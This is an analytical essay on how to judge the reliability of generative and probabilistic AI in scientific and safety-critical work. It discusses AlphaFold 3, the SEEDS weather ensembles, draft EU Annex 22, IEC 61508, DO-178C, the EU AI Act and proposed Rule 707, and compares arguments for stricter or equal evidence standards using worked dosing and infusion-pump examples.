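Ranking cannot help if all the candidates share an error. Many molecules exist in left- and right-handed forms. In one benchmark, Abramson and colleagues divided a candidate's score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped with the protein. Even so, 4.4% of the final predictions had the wrong handedness. After such a large penalty, a faulty candidate should normally rank first only if all 25 are faulty. If every candidate had the same independent chance of a fault, that chance would have to be about 88%. Much more likely, the model gets certain molecules wrong nearly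 every time, as with patient J.

Cereblon is another example. This protein is open on its own and closed when certain drugs attach to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, so ranking the candidates cannot yield the open form.

More candidates do help with some molecules. Predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets kept improving as the number of seeds rose to 1,000. Rathkopf cites the improvement with more candidates as independent evidence that the ranking tracks accuracy, but Abramson and colleagues say that other classes of molecule generally showed no large gain. The confidence head is only partly independent of the generator. Its different training goal helps it detect errors that the generator keeps making, but both use the same internal description of the molecule. A mistake in that description could lead to a wrong structure with a high confidence score.

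### SEEDS spreads its errors over an ensemble

SEEDS, a diffusion model from Google Research, generates additional forecasts for weather ensembles. Physics-based forecasts take so much computing that weather centres can run only 10 to 50 per cycle, but a precise estimate of a 1% chance needs about 10,000. In *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*, Li, Carver and colleagues (2024) used SEEDS to generate 512 new forecasts from two of the 31 in the US operational ensemble. SEEDS can produce 256 forecasts in about three minutes.

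Each member of the ensemble is a global map of one way the weather might turn out, so it isn't wrong just because the weather turns out differently. Rathkopf counts a member as a hallucination if it breaks the laws of physics. For example, warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm column of air must be taller to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map could show temperatures and pressures that are each plausible at every height but cannot occur together.

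Researchers can't write a test for every such combination. Li and colleagues checked that the maps had realistic spatial patterns and relationships between variables, but they acknowledge that individual maps may still contain hallucinations. SEEDS has no filter like AlphaFold 3's ranking, but each map contributes only 1/512 of the forecast, or about 0.2%, which limits the effect of any one hallucinated map. Rathkopf regards this as another way of qualifying an output, which works if hallucinated maps are neither too common nor too correlated.

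This protection is weaker for rare events, which are the main reason for wanting a large ensemble. Suppose that 26 of the 512 maps, about 5%, are physically impossible. If an event's probability is 50% among the other maps, it will be between 47% and 53% in the whole ensemble. But if it is 1% among the other maps, it could rise to about 6% in the whole ensemble.

The forecasts therefore need a separate test against real weather. Li and colleagues trained SEEDS on data from 2000 to 2019, used 2020 and 2021 to make choices about the model, and kept 2022 for the final test. One check was the rank histogram, which records where the actual value falls among the ensemble's sorted values for each day and place. Over many days, the actual value should fall in every position equally often. If it is usually near the top, the forecasts are too low, and if it is often at either end, the ensemble members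 are too similar.

By this measure, SEEDS was more reliable than the full ensemble of 31. A second version, which also learned from records of past weather, reduced a known tendency to forecast temperatures that were too low. It also had better Brier scores than the physics-based ensemble for extreme temperatures and winds. None of the 31 physics-based forecasts made a week before a July 2022 heatwave in Lisbon was as warm as the actual weather, but the SEEDS ensembles included such temperatures. The heatwave is weaker evidence than the full-year scores, because an ensemble whose forecasts were spread too widely would also have included it.

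A validation is only as reliable as the data the forecasts are compared with. The researchers had good enough historical records to test forecasts of temperature, pressure and wind, but they left out rain and snow because the records have important biases for these.

Other generative models forecast the weather without starting from a physics-based forecast. GenCast uses the current and previous states of the weather to generate a 15-day forecast in 12-hour steps. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* reports that GenCast is more accurate than the leading operational ensemble, from the European weather centre ECMWF.

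### The workflow as the unit

From these cases, Rathkopf concludes that we should assess the reliability of the whole workflow, which includes both the model and the procedures that filter or qualify its outputs. Even if a model will always produce some hallucinations, as he argues, the workflow can still be reliable.

His account builds on computational reliabilism, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's theory that a computation can justify a belief if it reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of that reliability can come from benchmarks, calibration and the standards of a scientific community. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado objects that rigorous use also requires knowledge of how and why a model fails, which deep networks generally do not provide.

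Rathkopf replies that the designers of a workflow need to know the conditions in which errors occur, and enough about the subject to catch them, but don't need to trace them inside the network. AlphaFold 3's developers knew that disordered regions are loose and exposed, so they could catch false structures there without finding the parameters responsible.

The formula for accepted answers supports this reply because it includes error rates but not their causes. But those rates can change. If a hospital starts treating a new group of patients and the model's failure rate doubles to 20%, the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 0.56% to about 1.3%, even if the checker works as well as before. The checker may also miss more of the new errors. An explanation of why the model fails would help the hospital anticipate these changes, so Alvarado's objection still has some force when conditions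 change.

Another possible objection comes from the philosopher Eamon Duede, who argues that AI in science only suggests hypotheses, which experiments then test. On this view, the workflow's reliability matters little because the experiment determines whether a hypothesis is accepted. Rathkopf answers that scientists already rely on judgments about reliability when they choose which hypotheses to pursue. An experiment is also a check, and often a very good one, but it is expensive and may come too late. For example, people have to decide whether to evacuate before they can know whether a storm forecast was right.

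A workflow can be reliable without its users knowing that it is. Rathkopf accepts that they can still gain knowledge from it, as people do from a good thermometer they have never tested. This is reasonable as a theory of knowledge, but a hospital deciding whether to use a workflow needs evidence that it is reliable.

Rathkopf also cautions that where scientists lack mature knowledge of the subject, it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow around a generative model, because they don't know what to filter out or how to qualify the rest.

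Checks could catch some errors in the chatbot's cefepime dose for the 11-year-old boy, but not all. A program could put the dose into the clearance equations and reject it if the predicted concentration fell below the target. But published values for the share of the drug that passes through the filter differ, so the program would sometimes accept a dose that is wrong for this boy. A hospital that replaced the chatbot with a rule-based program would have to choose among the same values. After the first dose, a laboratory could measure the actual concentration.

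## Rules that single out probabilistic output

Drug manufacturers in Europe may soon have to keep generative models out of their most important work, however good the checks on those models are. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft guideline on artificial intelligence in drug factories, which would become Annex 22 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The guide only interprets GMP, and the binding duties come from EU legislation (IntuitionLabs, 2026). But inspectors judge factories against the guide, so few manufacturers would ignore it.

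### What draft Annex 22 excludes

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to models trained on data and used in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, using a model to reject cracked vials on a production line would be critical, but using one to suggest titles for training slides would not.

Under the draft, a model for critical work must be static, meaning its parameters stay fixed during use, and deterministic. Manufacturers should not use a model for such work if it, "when given identical inputs, might not provide identical outputs". The next paragraph excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

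The draft calls models with varying output "probabilistic", which is confusing because many deterministic models output probabilities. A classifier that outputs a 93% chance of a crack is deterministic if it outputs 93% every time it receives the same image. The draft itself recommends recording such confidence scores and having the model output "undecided" when the score is very low.

Annex 22 excludes a model from critical work only if it was trained on data and meets at least one of three conditions: its output can vary, its parameters can change during use, or it is a generative model. A hand-written Monte Carlo simulation like the one for cefepime uses randomness but was not trained on data, so Annex 22 would not apply to it. The manufacturer would instead follow Annex 11, the existing part of the guide on computerised systems.

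### A language model that always repeats itself

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to pick out complaints that may point to a defective medicine, and the model misses 3% of them. The manufacturer then freezes the model's parameters, fixes the random seed and installs batch-invariant kernels, so the same complaint always gets the same answer. If 1,000 complaints point to real defects, the model should still miss about 30, and it will miss the same ones in every repeat of the test.

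This model meets the draft's conditions for static and deterministic models, although it makes the same errors as before. The manufacturer still could not use it, because the draft separately excludes large language models. That exclusion begins with "Following the above", which suggests that it is only a consequence of the earlier conditions. A manufacturer could argue that the reason for the exclusion no longer applies once the model is repeatable. However, the sentence contains no exception for repeatable models, so its wording still excludes this one.

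The identical-output condition can also exclude a better model in favour of a worse one. Suppose human inspectors miss 20 in 1,000 cracked vials. One camera model misses 15 and always gives the same verdict on the same image. A second misses one, but its rounding depends on how many images the computer processes together, so its verdict on a borderline crack occasionally changes. Read strictly, the draft permits the first model and excludes the second. The manufacturer could make the second model repeatable by always processing the same number of images at once, but it would still miss about as many cracks.

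Other clauses in the draft protect patients more directly. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. The test data must represent all common and rare variations and be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, and the model's developers must never have had access to them. If human inspectors miss 1% of cracked vials, then by the 3/p rule a model would have to correctly reject about 300 representative cracked vials, with no misses, to show at 95% confidence that it is at least as good. This number is the same whether or not the model's verdicts vary.

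Some of these clauses would be harder for a language model to meet than the identical-output condition. Testers of critical models must record which features of the input contributed to each decision, and reviewers must check that those features are appropriate. This is easier for a classifier that marks a crack on an image than for a model that writes a page of text. A manufacturer must also control every change to the model, which it can't do if an outside provider updates the model without notice.

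### What human reviewers can miss

The draft allows generative AI in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for checking that the outputs suit their purpose. The draft's other principles are optional for such work.

When the draft allows a model in critical work, the manufacturer may test it less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then keep records and monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. For some processes, a person may have to review every output.

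In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in which such review failed. A client's tool read reports of deviations from normal production and proposed a risk level for each, which the quality team then approved. Each proposal looked reasonable. But when Bhandari's team compared results by site, they found that the tool always rated one site's deviations medium or low. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the model rated it low, or medium at best, even though some of those deviations should have been high-risk.

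Suppose that 15% of the site's deviations really were high-risk. Ten reports in a row would then include no high-risk deviations about one time in five, so a reviewer would have little reason for suspicion. Forty in a row would include none only about once in 670 times. Reviewers could have found the problem by looking at a few months of ratings together. Submitting the same report twice would not have revealed it, because the model made this error consistently.

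The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. A hospital could do the same before using a dosing model on a new group of patients.

### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency's notice *Good manufacturing practice* reports that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. The agency was still considering what to do about this when it arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. It planned an open first day for experts to present evidence and a closed second day for the group drafting the annex.

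Most of EMA's questions were about guardrails, the controls that manufacturers might put around a model. EMA asked how reliably they can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations, wrong recommendations and fabricated data, and what should happen when one fails or detects uncertainty. It also asked how much human oversight would still be necessary, and how guardrails could stay effective after the model changes. Another question was about guardrails that run on a supplier's computers, outside the manufacturer's direct control.

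EMA also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails. Manufacturers could measure the error rates of the model and the guardrail, as they would for any checker. They would need to repeat the measurements after a model update, since the new version may make errors the guardrail was not designed to catch.

EMA asked two questions about the limits of this approach. The first was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. The second was whether guardrails could require so much effort that manufacturers should not use generative AI for certain critical functions. These are better questions than whether a model gives the same output each time. The answers will depend on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to catch it in time.

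SciLife reports that the workshop took place but did not change the draft. In February 2026 EMA expected a final document by the end of the year, but Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November. No final text or workshop report appears to have followed by the start of December, so the exclusion is still a proposal, and EMA may drop it.

EMA has already worked with FDA, the US medicines regulator, on broader guidance for drug development. The ten principles in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and risk-based performance assessment, but not repeatable output. They don't cover manufacturing, so EMA's decision there remains open.

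### Rules with other triggers

Several other rules apply to software whose errors can do serious harm, whether or not its output varies between runs. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics, DO-178C covers aircraft software, and Rule 707 is a proposed rule of evidence for US federal courts.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Effect of making a model repeatable |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Learning and critical use, with exclusion if the output can vary, the parameters can change or the model is generative | Meets one condition, but generative AI stays excluded |
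| IEC 61508 | Consequence and likelihood of an accident | None on the required level |
| DO-178C | Consequence of a failure | None on the required level |
| EU AI Act | Learning or another form of inference, then use | None on the classification |
| Rule 707, 2025 version | Use of a machine's output like an expert's opinion | None on whether the rule applies |
| Rule 707, 2026 version | Use of an AI system's output like an expert's opinion | May help to show reliability |

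Engineers who follow IEC 61508 start with the accident that a safety system is supposed to prevent. They estimate how severe it would be and how often the danger would arise, then work out how much the system must reduce the risk. That reduction determines which of four safety integrity levels the system must meet. A system that acts only when a danger arises must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed at level 1, and less than once in every 10,000 at level 4.

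Suppose that the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a program must then open a valve. If an explosion could kill several workers, the company might accept one explosion in 50,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which is level 3. If an accident could cause only minor injuries, the company might accept one in 500 years. The system may then fail once in 50 demands, which is level 1. By the 3/p rule, showing this through testing alone would take about 15,000 tests without a failure in the first case and 150 in the second, even if the program were the same.

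These limits apply to the whole safety system, including the sensor and the valve. For the software, the standard mainly prescribes development methods, with stricter ones at higher levels. For example, it makes no recommendation about formal methods at level 1 but highly recommends them at level 4. Its 2010 edition also lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards. This restricts a technology, but developers can still use the technology if they justify the choice.

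DO-178C has five levels, based on the worst effect a software error could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and its developers must meet 71 objectives. The number falls to 26 at level D, for minor effects, and to zero at level E, for software with no effect on safety.

DO-178C bases the amount of evidence on the consequences of failure, but some of its methods suit written rules better than learned ones. At level C, testers must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A neural network's code is mostly additions and multiplications, with few decisions, so one input may run nearly all of it. Testers could meet these objectives and still know very little about what the network does with other inputs. Making the network deterministic wouldn't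 help, because the behaviour that needs testing comes from the learned parameters, not the code.

### How the EU AI Act classifies by use

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Draft Annex 22 repeats this definition in its glossary. The Act generally does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so whether it applies often depends on whether a system uses machine learning.

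Most of the duties then depend on how a system is used. The Act prohibits some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and treats others, such as assessing job applicants, as high-risk. A system that an employer uses to choose whom to hire is therefore high-risk, whether it is a classifier that always gives an applicant the same score or a chatbot whose score changes between runs.

Developers of high-risk systems must ensure that they are appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. This does not seem to require identical outputs. A chatbot that phrases its assessments differently each time could be consistently accurate, but one that accepts an application on Monday and rejects the same one on Tuesday would be much harder to defend.

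The Act also has duties specific to generative AI, such as marking synthetic images so that software can detect them. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and further ones if a model poses systemic risks, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These rules depend on what a model produces, how general it is or how much computing went into it, not on whether its output varies between runs.

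A rule that classifies models by use can leave an important use off its list. The model that rejects cracked vials would be critical under Annex 22 but probably not high-risk under the AI Act, whose lists do not cover medicines manufacturing.

### A machine's conclusion as evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness's opinion in US federal court to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this requirement by submitting a program's conclusion without an expert. Proskauer, a law firm, cites an example from the committee that drafts the rules: an AI report in a malpractice case that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such a report.

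The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence", with an exemption for simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposed the rule, described it as a response to the spread of probabilistic and generative programs, but the text was not limited to these. If a party had used the cefepime simulation without expert testimony to prove that a hospital's dose was too low, the simulation's output would have had to meet the same requirements as a chatbot's answer.

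Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, warned that the rule could make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely accept. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The US Department of Justice thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem.

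Minutes published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) show that the committee considered limiting the rule to machine learning but decided against it because the term is not clearly defined and its meaning keeps changing.

In May 2026 the committee revised the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. Under the new text in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

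One of the points the accompanying note lists for judges to consider is whether the output can be reproduced or audited. A chatbot that gives a different diagnosis each time could therefore face objections, but variation alone would not exclude its answer. Judges would also consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

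The note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. Judges should usually exclude their output unless validation studies show a low error rate and an expert can describe the training. One judge questioned whether such evidence should reach a jury when someone's liberty is at stake. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, compared it to evidence from sniffer dogs. Nobody knows how a dog reached its conclusion, but a court can find out that the dog was properly trained and has been accurate in, say, 800 situations. If those were all the dog's trials, and they resembled the case in court, the 3/p rule would put its error rate below about 0.4% at 95% confidence. The same calculation would work for a machine, though a party that reported only successful trials would make either the dog or the machine look more accurate than it was.

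The revised definition may not be much narrower than the old one. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A hand-written dose calculator makes recommendations, so it seems to qualify. Under the note, judges are to consider a longer description from Congress, which mentions building models through automated analysis and might exclude the calculator. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that when the committee consulted experts on 15 October 2026, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

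Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to seek more public comment yet, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

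Ontario is closer to adopting rules of its own. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal that the province's attorney general was reviewing in November. It would require parties who use AI to disclose the system, its training methods and their prompts, whether or not the system gives the same answer twice. An opponent could use the prompt and the system's name to try to reproduce the answer, but might well get a different one from a commercial chatbot.

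## Arguments for and against stricter requirements

People who want stricter rules for generative models may be asking for any of four things. Suppose a hospital accepts a rule-based dosing program once tests show, at 95% confidence, that it recommends a dangerous dose less than once in 1,000 uses. By the 3/p rule, that takes about 3,000 representative cases without a failure. The hospital could be stricter with a generative model in these ways:

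| Meaning of "stricter" | What the hospital would demand |
|---|---|
| A lower permitted failure rate | Less than one dangerous dose in 10,000 uses, which takes about 30,000 cases |
| More evidence for the same rate | One in 1,000 at 99.9% confidence, which takes about 6,900 cases |
| A different kind of evidence | One in 1,000, plus a study of patients unlike those in the training data |
| Exclusion | Nothing, because no evidence would change the decision |

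In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Mary Shaw (2026), a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a notation that distinguishes the first three kinds of strictness. It records every claim about a system as four entries: an attribute, its value, its credibility (the degree of confidence in the value) and its provenance (the value's source, such as a requirement, a measurement or a proof). A lower permitted failure rate changes the value, more evidence raises the credibility, and a different kind of evidence changes the provenance. Shaw designed the notation for software in general, but it is useful here because a good argument for one kind of strictness may not support another.

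### The case for special treatment

Shaw thinks generative AI poses a new problem because its results are predictions, which in her view "inherently limits assurances about the results to probabilistic assertions". Engineers already deal with nondeterminism, for example in physical devices, but she considers the statistical basis of language models different in kind.

A probabilistic assurance can be strong, as the Miller–Rabin test shows, and it is the only kind that testing alone can give, even for a hand-written program. Engineers can often go beyond testing by reading a program and working out what it will do with an input nobody has tried, but they can't do this with a language model's billions of parameters. This is a real difference, but a trained classifier has the same limitation even if it always gives the same answer to the same input.

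Shaw also worries that people never write down much of what they know, so it is missing from the training data. She recalls a chemical plant that moved its operators into a central control room, where they could see all the measurements but no longer noticed the smells and sounds that used to warn them of trouble. A model trained on the plant's records would miss those signs too, as would a program someone wrote from the same records. Her other worry is that people who ask a model for software in ordinary language skip the step of writing a specification and checking that it expresses what they need.

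Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and Shaw's colleague, also bases his argument on the missing specification. Engineers usually build safety-critical systems using the V-model. They break the requirements for the whole system into detailed requirements for each part, then test each part against its own requirements and the assembled system against the original ones. In an interview reposted as PJ Media's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman says that with machine learning "you don't know how to write the requirements". Nobody can define a pedestrian by the brightness of pixels, so developers show the network labelled pictures. Testers can show it more pictures, but they have no detailed requirement to test it against.

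According to Shaw, Koopman also says that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic and not rigorous. The argument from the missing requirement is better, since it also applies to a network that always gives the same answer. Koopman doesn't think conventional methods guarantee safety either. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he says that machine learning "breaks the usual assumptions behind safety and security", but also that perfect software can do something dangerous.

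It may be too strong to say that machine learning "breaks" the V-model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts each phase of the model to machine learning. If training data replace a specification, engineers can at least set requirements for the data's collection and quality. The National Academies still conclude that this adaptation needs a new engineering discipline. Koopman's argument therefore supports requiring a different kind of evidence more than exclusion.

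In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Mary Cummings (2025), an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argues for excluding generative AI from weapon control and from any other system whose failure could injure or kill people. The ban would last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have real-world test facilities, so she is in effect asking for a kind of evidence that doesn't exist yet.

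Cummings plots AI systems by how likely a failure is to kill or severely injure people and how likely the system is to give different outputs for the same input. Generative AI in weapons is at the top of both scales. But Cummings assumes that every neural network gives different outputs each time it runs, which a trained classifier ordinarily does not. The second scale is also a poor guide to danger. In one of her examples, a drone's vision system mistakes a truck for a tank with high confidence. If the system made the same mistake about that truck every time, it would score lower on that scale but be no safer.

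Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also blames randomness for hallucinations, calling them inherent to these models "given their probabilistic nature". However, we shouldn't expect fixing the random seed to make hallucinations any rarer.

Cummings has a stronger argument about time. Remote operators can step in when a self-driving car can't handle a situation, but a weapon may act too quickly for that. Frequent false information can also overload operators until they accept whatever the machine recommends. This argument depends on the lack of an effective check, so it would apply equally to a deterministic system that made as many mistakes. The argument also doesn't depend on her performance figures, which mostly concern GPT-4, a 2023 model, and are a poor guide to current models.

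In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) rejects a general ban on AI in weapons as impractical because smart home devices and commercial aircraft use the same techniques. She calls for rigorous testing on physical ranges instead, though she considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) makes a more limited case about computer code. Programmers make mistakes because they are tired, misunderstand a request or underestimate a risk, and a few plant flaws on purpose. Language models copy insecure patterns that are common in their training data, or lose track of a rule from earlier in a long project. The resulting flaws can look alike, but Chacón Sartori argues that testers should check for the errors typical of each source.

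He treats random variation as one of the differences and recommends running a model several times and analysing the results statistically, as researchers do with optimisation algorithms that take random steps. But one of his best examples doesn't depend on chance. If a faulty script replaced a C++ output command with Python's "print" throughout the training data, the model would consistently write C++ that doesn't work.

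He expects the objection that people also rely on pattern matching, and replies that people can recognise and correct their own mistakes in ways that models can't. This difference was already less clear-cut when he wrote, in May 2025. He cites promising results from agents that correct their own code, though their early mistakes tended to persist.

Models and programmers make errors for different reasons, so it makes sense to look for their errors in different places. But this doesn't show that we should accept fewer errors from a model than from a programmer. A flaw that exposes a patient's records does the patient the same harm whether a model or a programmer wrote the code.

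### The case for one standard

Supporters of a single standard can argue from the interests of the people who might be harmed. Suppose the hospital permits one dangerous dose in 1,000 from its rule-based program but only one in 10,000 from a generative model. For every 100,000 patients, it would accept 100 dangerous doses from the program but only ten from the model. Patients who depend on the program could reasonably object that the hospital gives their safety less weight.

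People may care about more than the number of injuries. A patient harmed by a formula may be able to learn which line was wrong, which usually isn't possible with a neural network. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) questions whether safety just means minimising total risk, and gives the example of a car that blocks a fire engine. He allows for safety constraints, which are limits that the people affected impose on a system. But such constraints can also be the same for everyone. US law forbids drivers to pass a stopped school bus, and Cummings reports that Waymo had to recall its self-driving cars because they kept doing so.

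Shaw gives a second argument for one standard, despite her doubts about AI. She grants that real specifications are incomplete, change over time and vary in rigour, whatever the software. One of her examples, which Nancy Leveson described 40 years ago, is a chemical reactor controlled by a program that used neither machine learning nor randomness. If a fault occurred, the program was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the program had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated.

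Shaw also points out that engineers check data less often than code, and cites the CrowdStrike outage, which affected 8.5 million computers. She wants a catalogue that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and rigour, so that engineers can put AI "on the same footing" as their other tools.

Like Cummings, Shaw charts applications by the consequences of failure, but her other scale is the degree of automation, meaning how unlikely a person is to notice a problem and intervene. She requires more confidence when the consequences are more serious and intervention is less likely. The degree of automation is a better basis for rules than Cummings's scale of non-determinism. Rules based on it would be stricter for a lookup table that controls an infusion pump unattended than for a chatbot whose every answer a pharmacist checks.

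A third argument against stricter requirements is that if a rule excludes a model, a person or another system has to do the task instead, and may make more errors. Suppose that doctors on a night shift prescribe a dangerous dose 2% of the time and a model does so 0.5% of the time. Over 10,000 prescriptions, excluding the model would lead to 150 additional dangerous doses. The PJ Media post about Koopman ends with a similar challenge about how to prove that human drivers are safe.

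This argument depends on measured failure rates for both the model and the process it would replace. A hospital that knows neither may sensibly keep its doctors in charge, because colleagues have experience catching doctors' mistakes. But a ban can prevent people from getting the evidence needed to measure these rates. Cummings raises this objection to her own proposal. Until self-driving cars were on public roads, nobody knew how often they would brake for obstacles that weren't there. Her answer is to build test ranges, which would expose some of these failures without endangering the public.

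### Why equal targets can need unequal evidence

Someone who accepts equal targets can still ask for more evidence about a system whose failures are harder to foresee. Suppose the hospital permits a dangerous dose in 0.1% of cases. Tests put the failure rate at 0.05% for both a written formula and a learned model, but 2% of future patients will be of a kind that the tests didn't include. If r is the failure rate among those patients, then

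overall failure rate = 0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × r

Pharmacologists may be able to show from the equations that r is at most 1% for the formula, in which case its overall failure rate would be at most 0.069%, within the limit. If nobody can make such an argument for the learned model, its r might be 50%, and its overall failure rate would then be about 1.05%, roughly ten times the limit. Although both have passed the same tests and must meet the same target, the hospital has good reason to accept only the formula.

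The hospital could solve this problem by testing the model on such patients or by sending them all to a pharmacist. Koopman (2025) asks for something similar from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. He says a complete case must also cover who or what takes over when the system leaves that environment. Dai and colleagues would test a system under the conditions engineers expect and also under the worst changes within a range the engineers define.

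Self-driving cars provide some evidence that learned systems fail in ways their developers don't foresee. Cummings divides self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four types. In half of the crashes, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly because the car had braked for something that wasn't there. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% came from missed objects, and 7% came from planning mistakes. Developers had anticipated only the last two types, so 83% of the crashes were of types that emerged only after the cars were in use.

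That share is probably too high. Human drivers are also hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, so some of the first group may be ordinary accidents. Cummings's 2025 paper put crashes from false detections at only twice the number from missed ones, which would be about 20% of the total. Even then, more than half of the crashes would be of types nobody had anticipated.

Some of these surprises had little to do with learning. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving one, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The self-driving car had no sensors to detect anything underneath it, an omission that engineers could also make in a car controlled by hand-written rules. The crash data also concern systems that recognise objects and plan routes, so they are evidence about learned systems in general more than about generative ones.

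Developers don't foresee every failure of hand-written software either, as CrowdStrike found in its 2024 outage. How well anyone can predict a program's behavior on untested inputs depends on the program. A large hand-written system that nobody fully understands may need more evidence of reliability than a small learned model with a narrow task.

### Four systems and one infusion pump

To compare the arguments, suppose four systems could control the same infusion pump, and an overdose does the same harm whichever system causes it. The hospital permits one overdose in 10,000 patients.

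Engineers wrote the first of the four drug pump systems by hand and proved that its settings always keep the predicted drug concentration within a safe range. The second is a deterministic classifier trained to choose one of ten standard settings for each patient. The third is a generative model that writes a new schedule for each patient, which the pump carries out without any check. In the fourth, the same model must also write a proof that its schedule keeps the predicted concentration within the safe range, and the pump starts only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

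| System | Evidence that overdoses are rare enough | Evidence needed for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Proved program | The proof, plus studies showing that the equations fit the patients | A new proof |
| Learned classifier | About 30,000 representative cases without an overdose | Another test, often with the same answer key |
| Unchecked generator | About 33,000 cases, if reviewers miss 10% of overdoses | Another test, with every schedule reviewed again |
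| Generator with a proof checker | A sound checker, plus the same studies of the equations | None about overdoses, but a new measurement of how often it gets a schedule accepted |

If the equations are badly wrong for one patient in 1,000, the proved program could still cause ten times as many overdoses as the hospital permits. Only measurements from patients can rule this out, and doing so by testing alone would again take about 30,000 of them. But those measurements would support every program proved against the same equations, whereas a test of a learned model applies only to the version tested.

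For the classifier, specialists can mark in advance which of the ten settings would be safe for each case. They can reuse those answers for the next version, as long as the developers haven't seen them. The generator's schedules can differ with every version, so reviewers have to read them all again. At five minutes each, 33,000 schedules would take 2,750 hours.

The checked generator needs almost the same evidence about overdoses as the proved program, as one would expect from Rathkopf's view that we should assess whole workflows, but there are two differences. First, its specification has to be more complete. Engineers can read the proved program and see what it does within the safe range, but the generator may write any schedule the specification allows, even one that requires a nurse to change the rate every five minutes all night. Second, the generator may fail to write an acceptable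 proof. If the resulting delay could harm the patient, the hospital has to count a missing schedule as a failure too, so the model's own success rate matters again.

Changing only the randomness would not change how much evidence about overdoses either system needs. If the proved program chose at random between two schedules, both proved safe, it would need no more evidence than before. If the hospital fixed the unchecked generator's random seed, making its output repeatable, the generator would still need about 33,000 cases. An argument that rests only on randomness would therefore add unnecessary requirements for the randomised program and remove necessary ones from the repeatable generator.

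| Argument for stricter treatment | What it depends on | Systems it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations follow from a model's probabilistic nature (Khlaaf) | Randomness | Both generators, while they sample |
| Different answers to the same input add to the danger (Cummings) | Randomness | Both generators, while they sample |
| Nobody can write detailed requirements (Koopman) | Learning | Classifier and unchecked generator |
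| Model errors have different causes from human ones (Chacón Sartori) | Learning | Classifier and both generators |
| A request in ordinary language has no specification to check against (Shaw) | Openness of output | Unchecked generator |
| Nobody can intervene in time (Cummings) | Weak checking | Classifier and unchecked generator |

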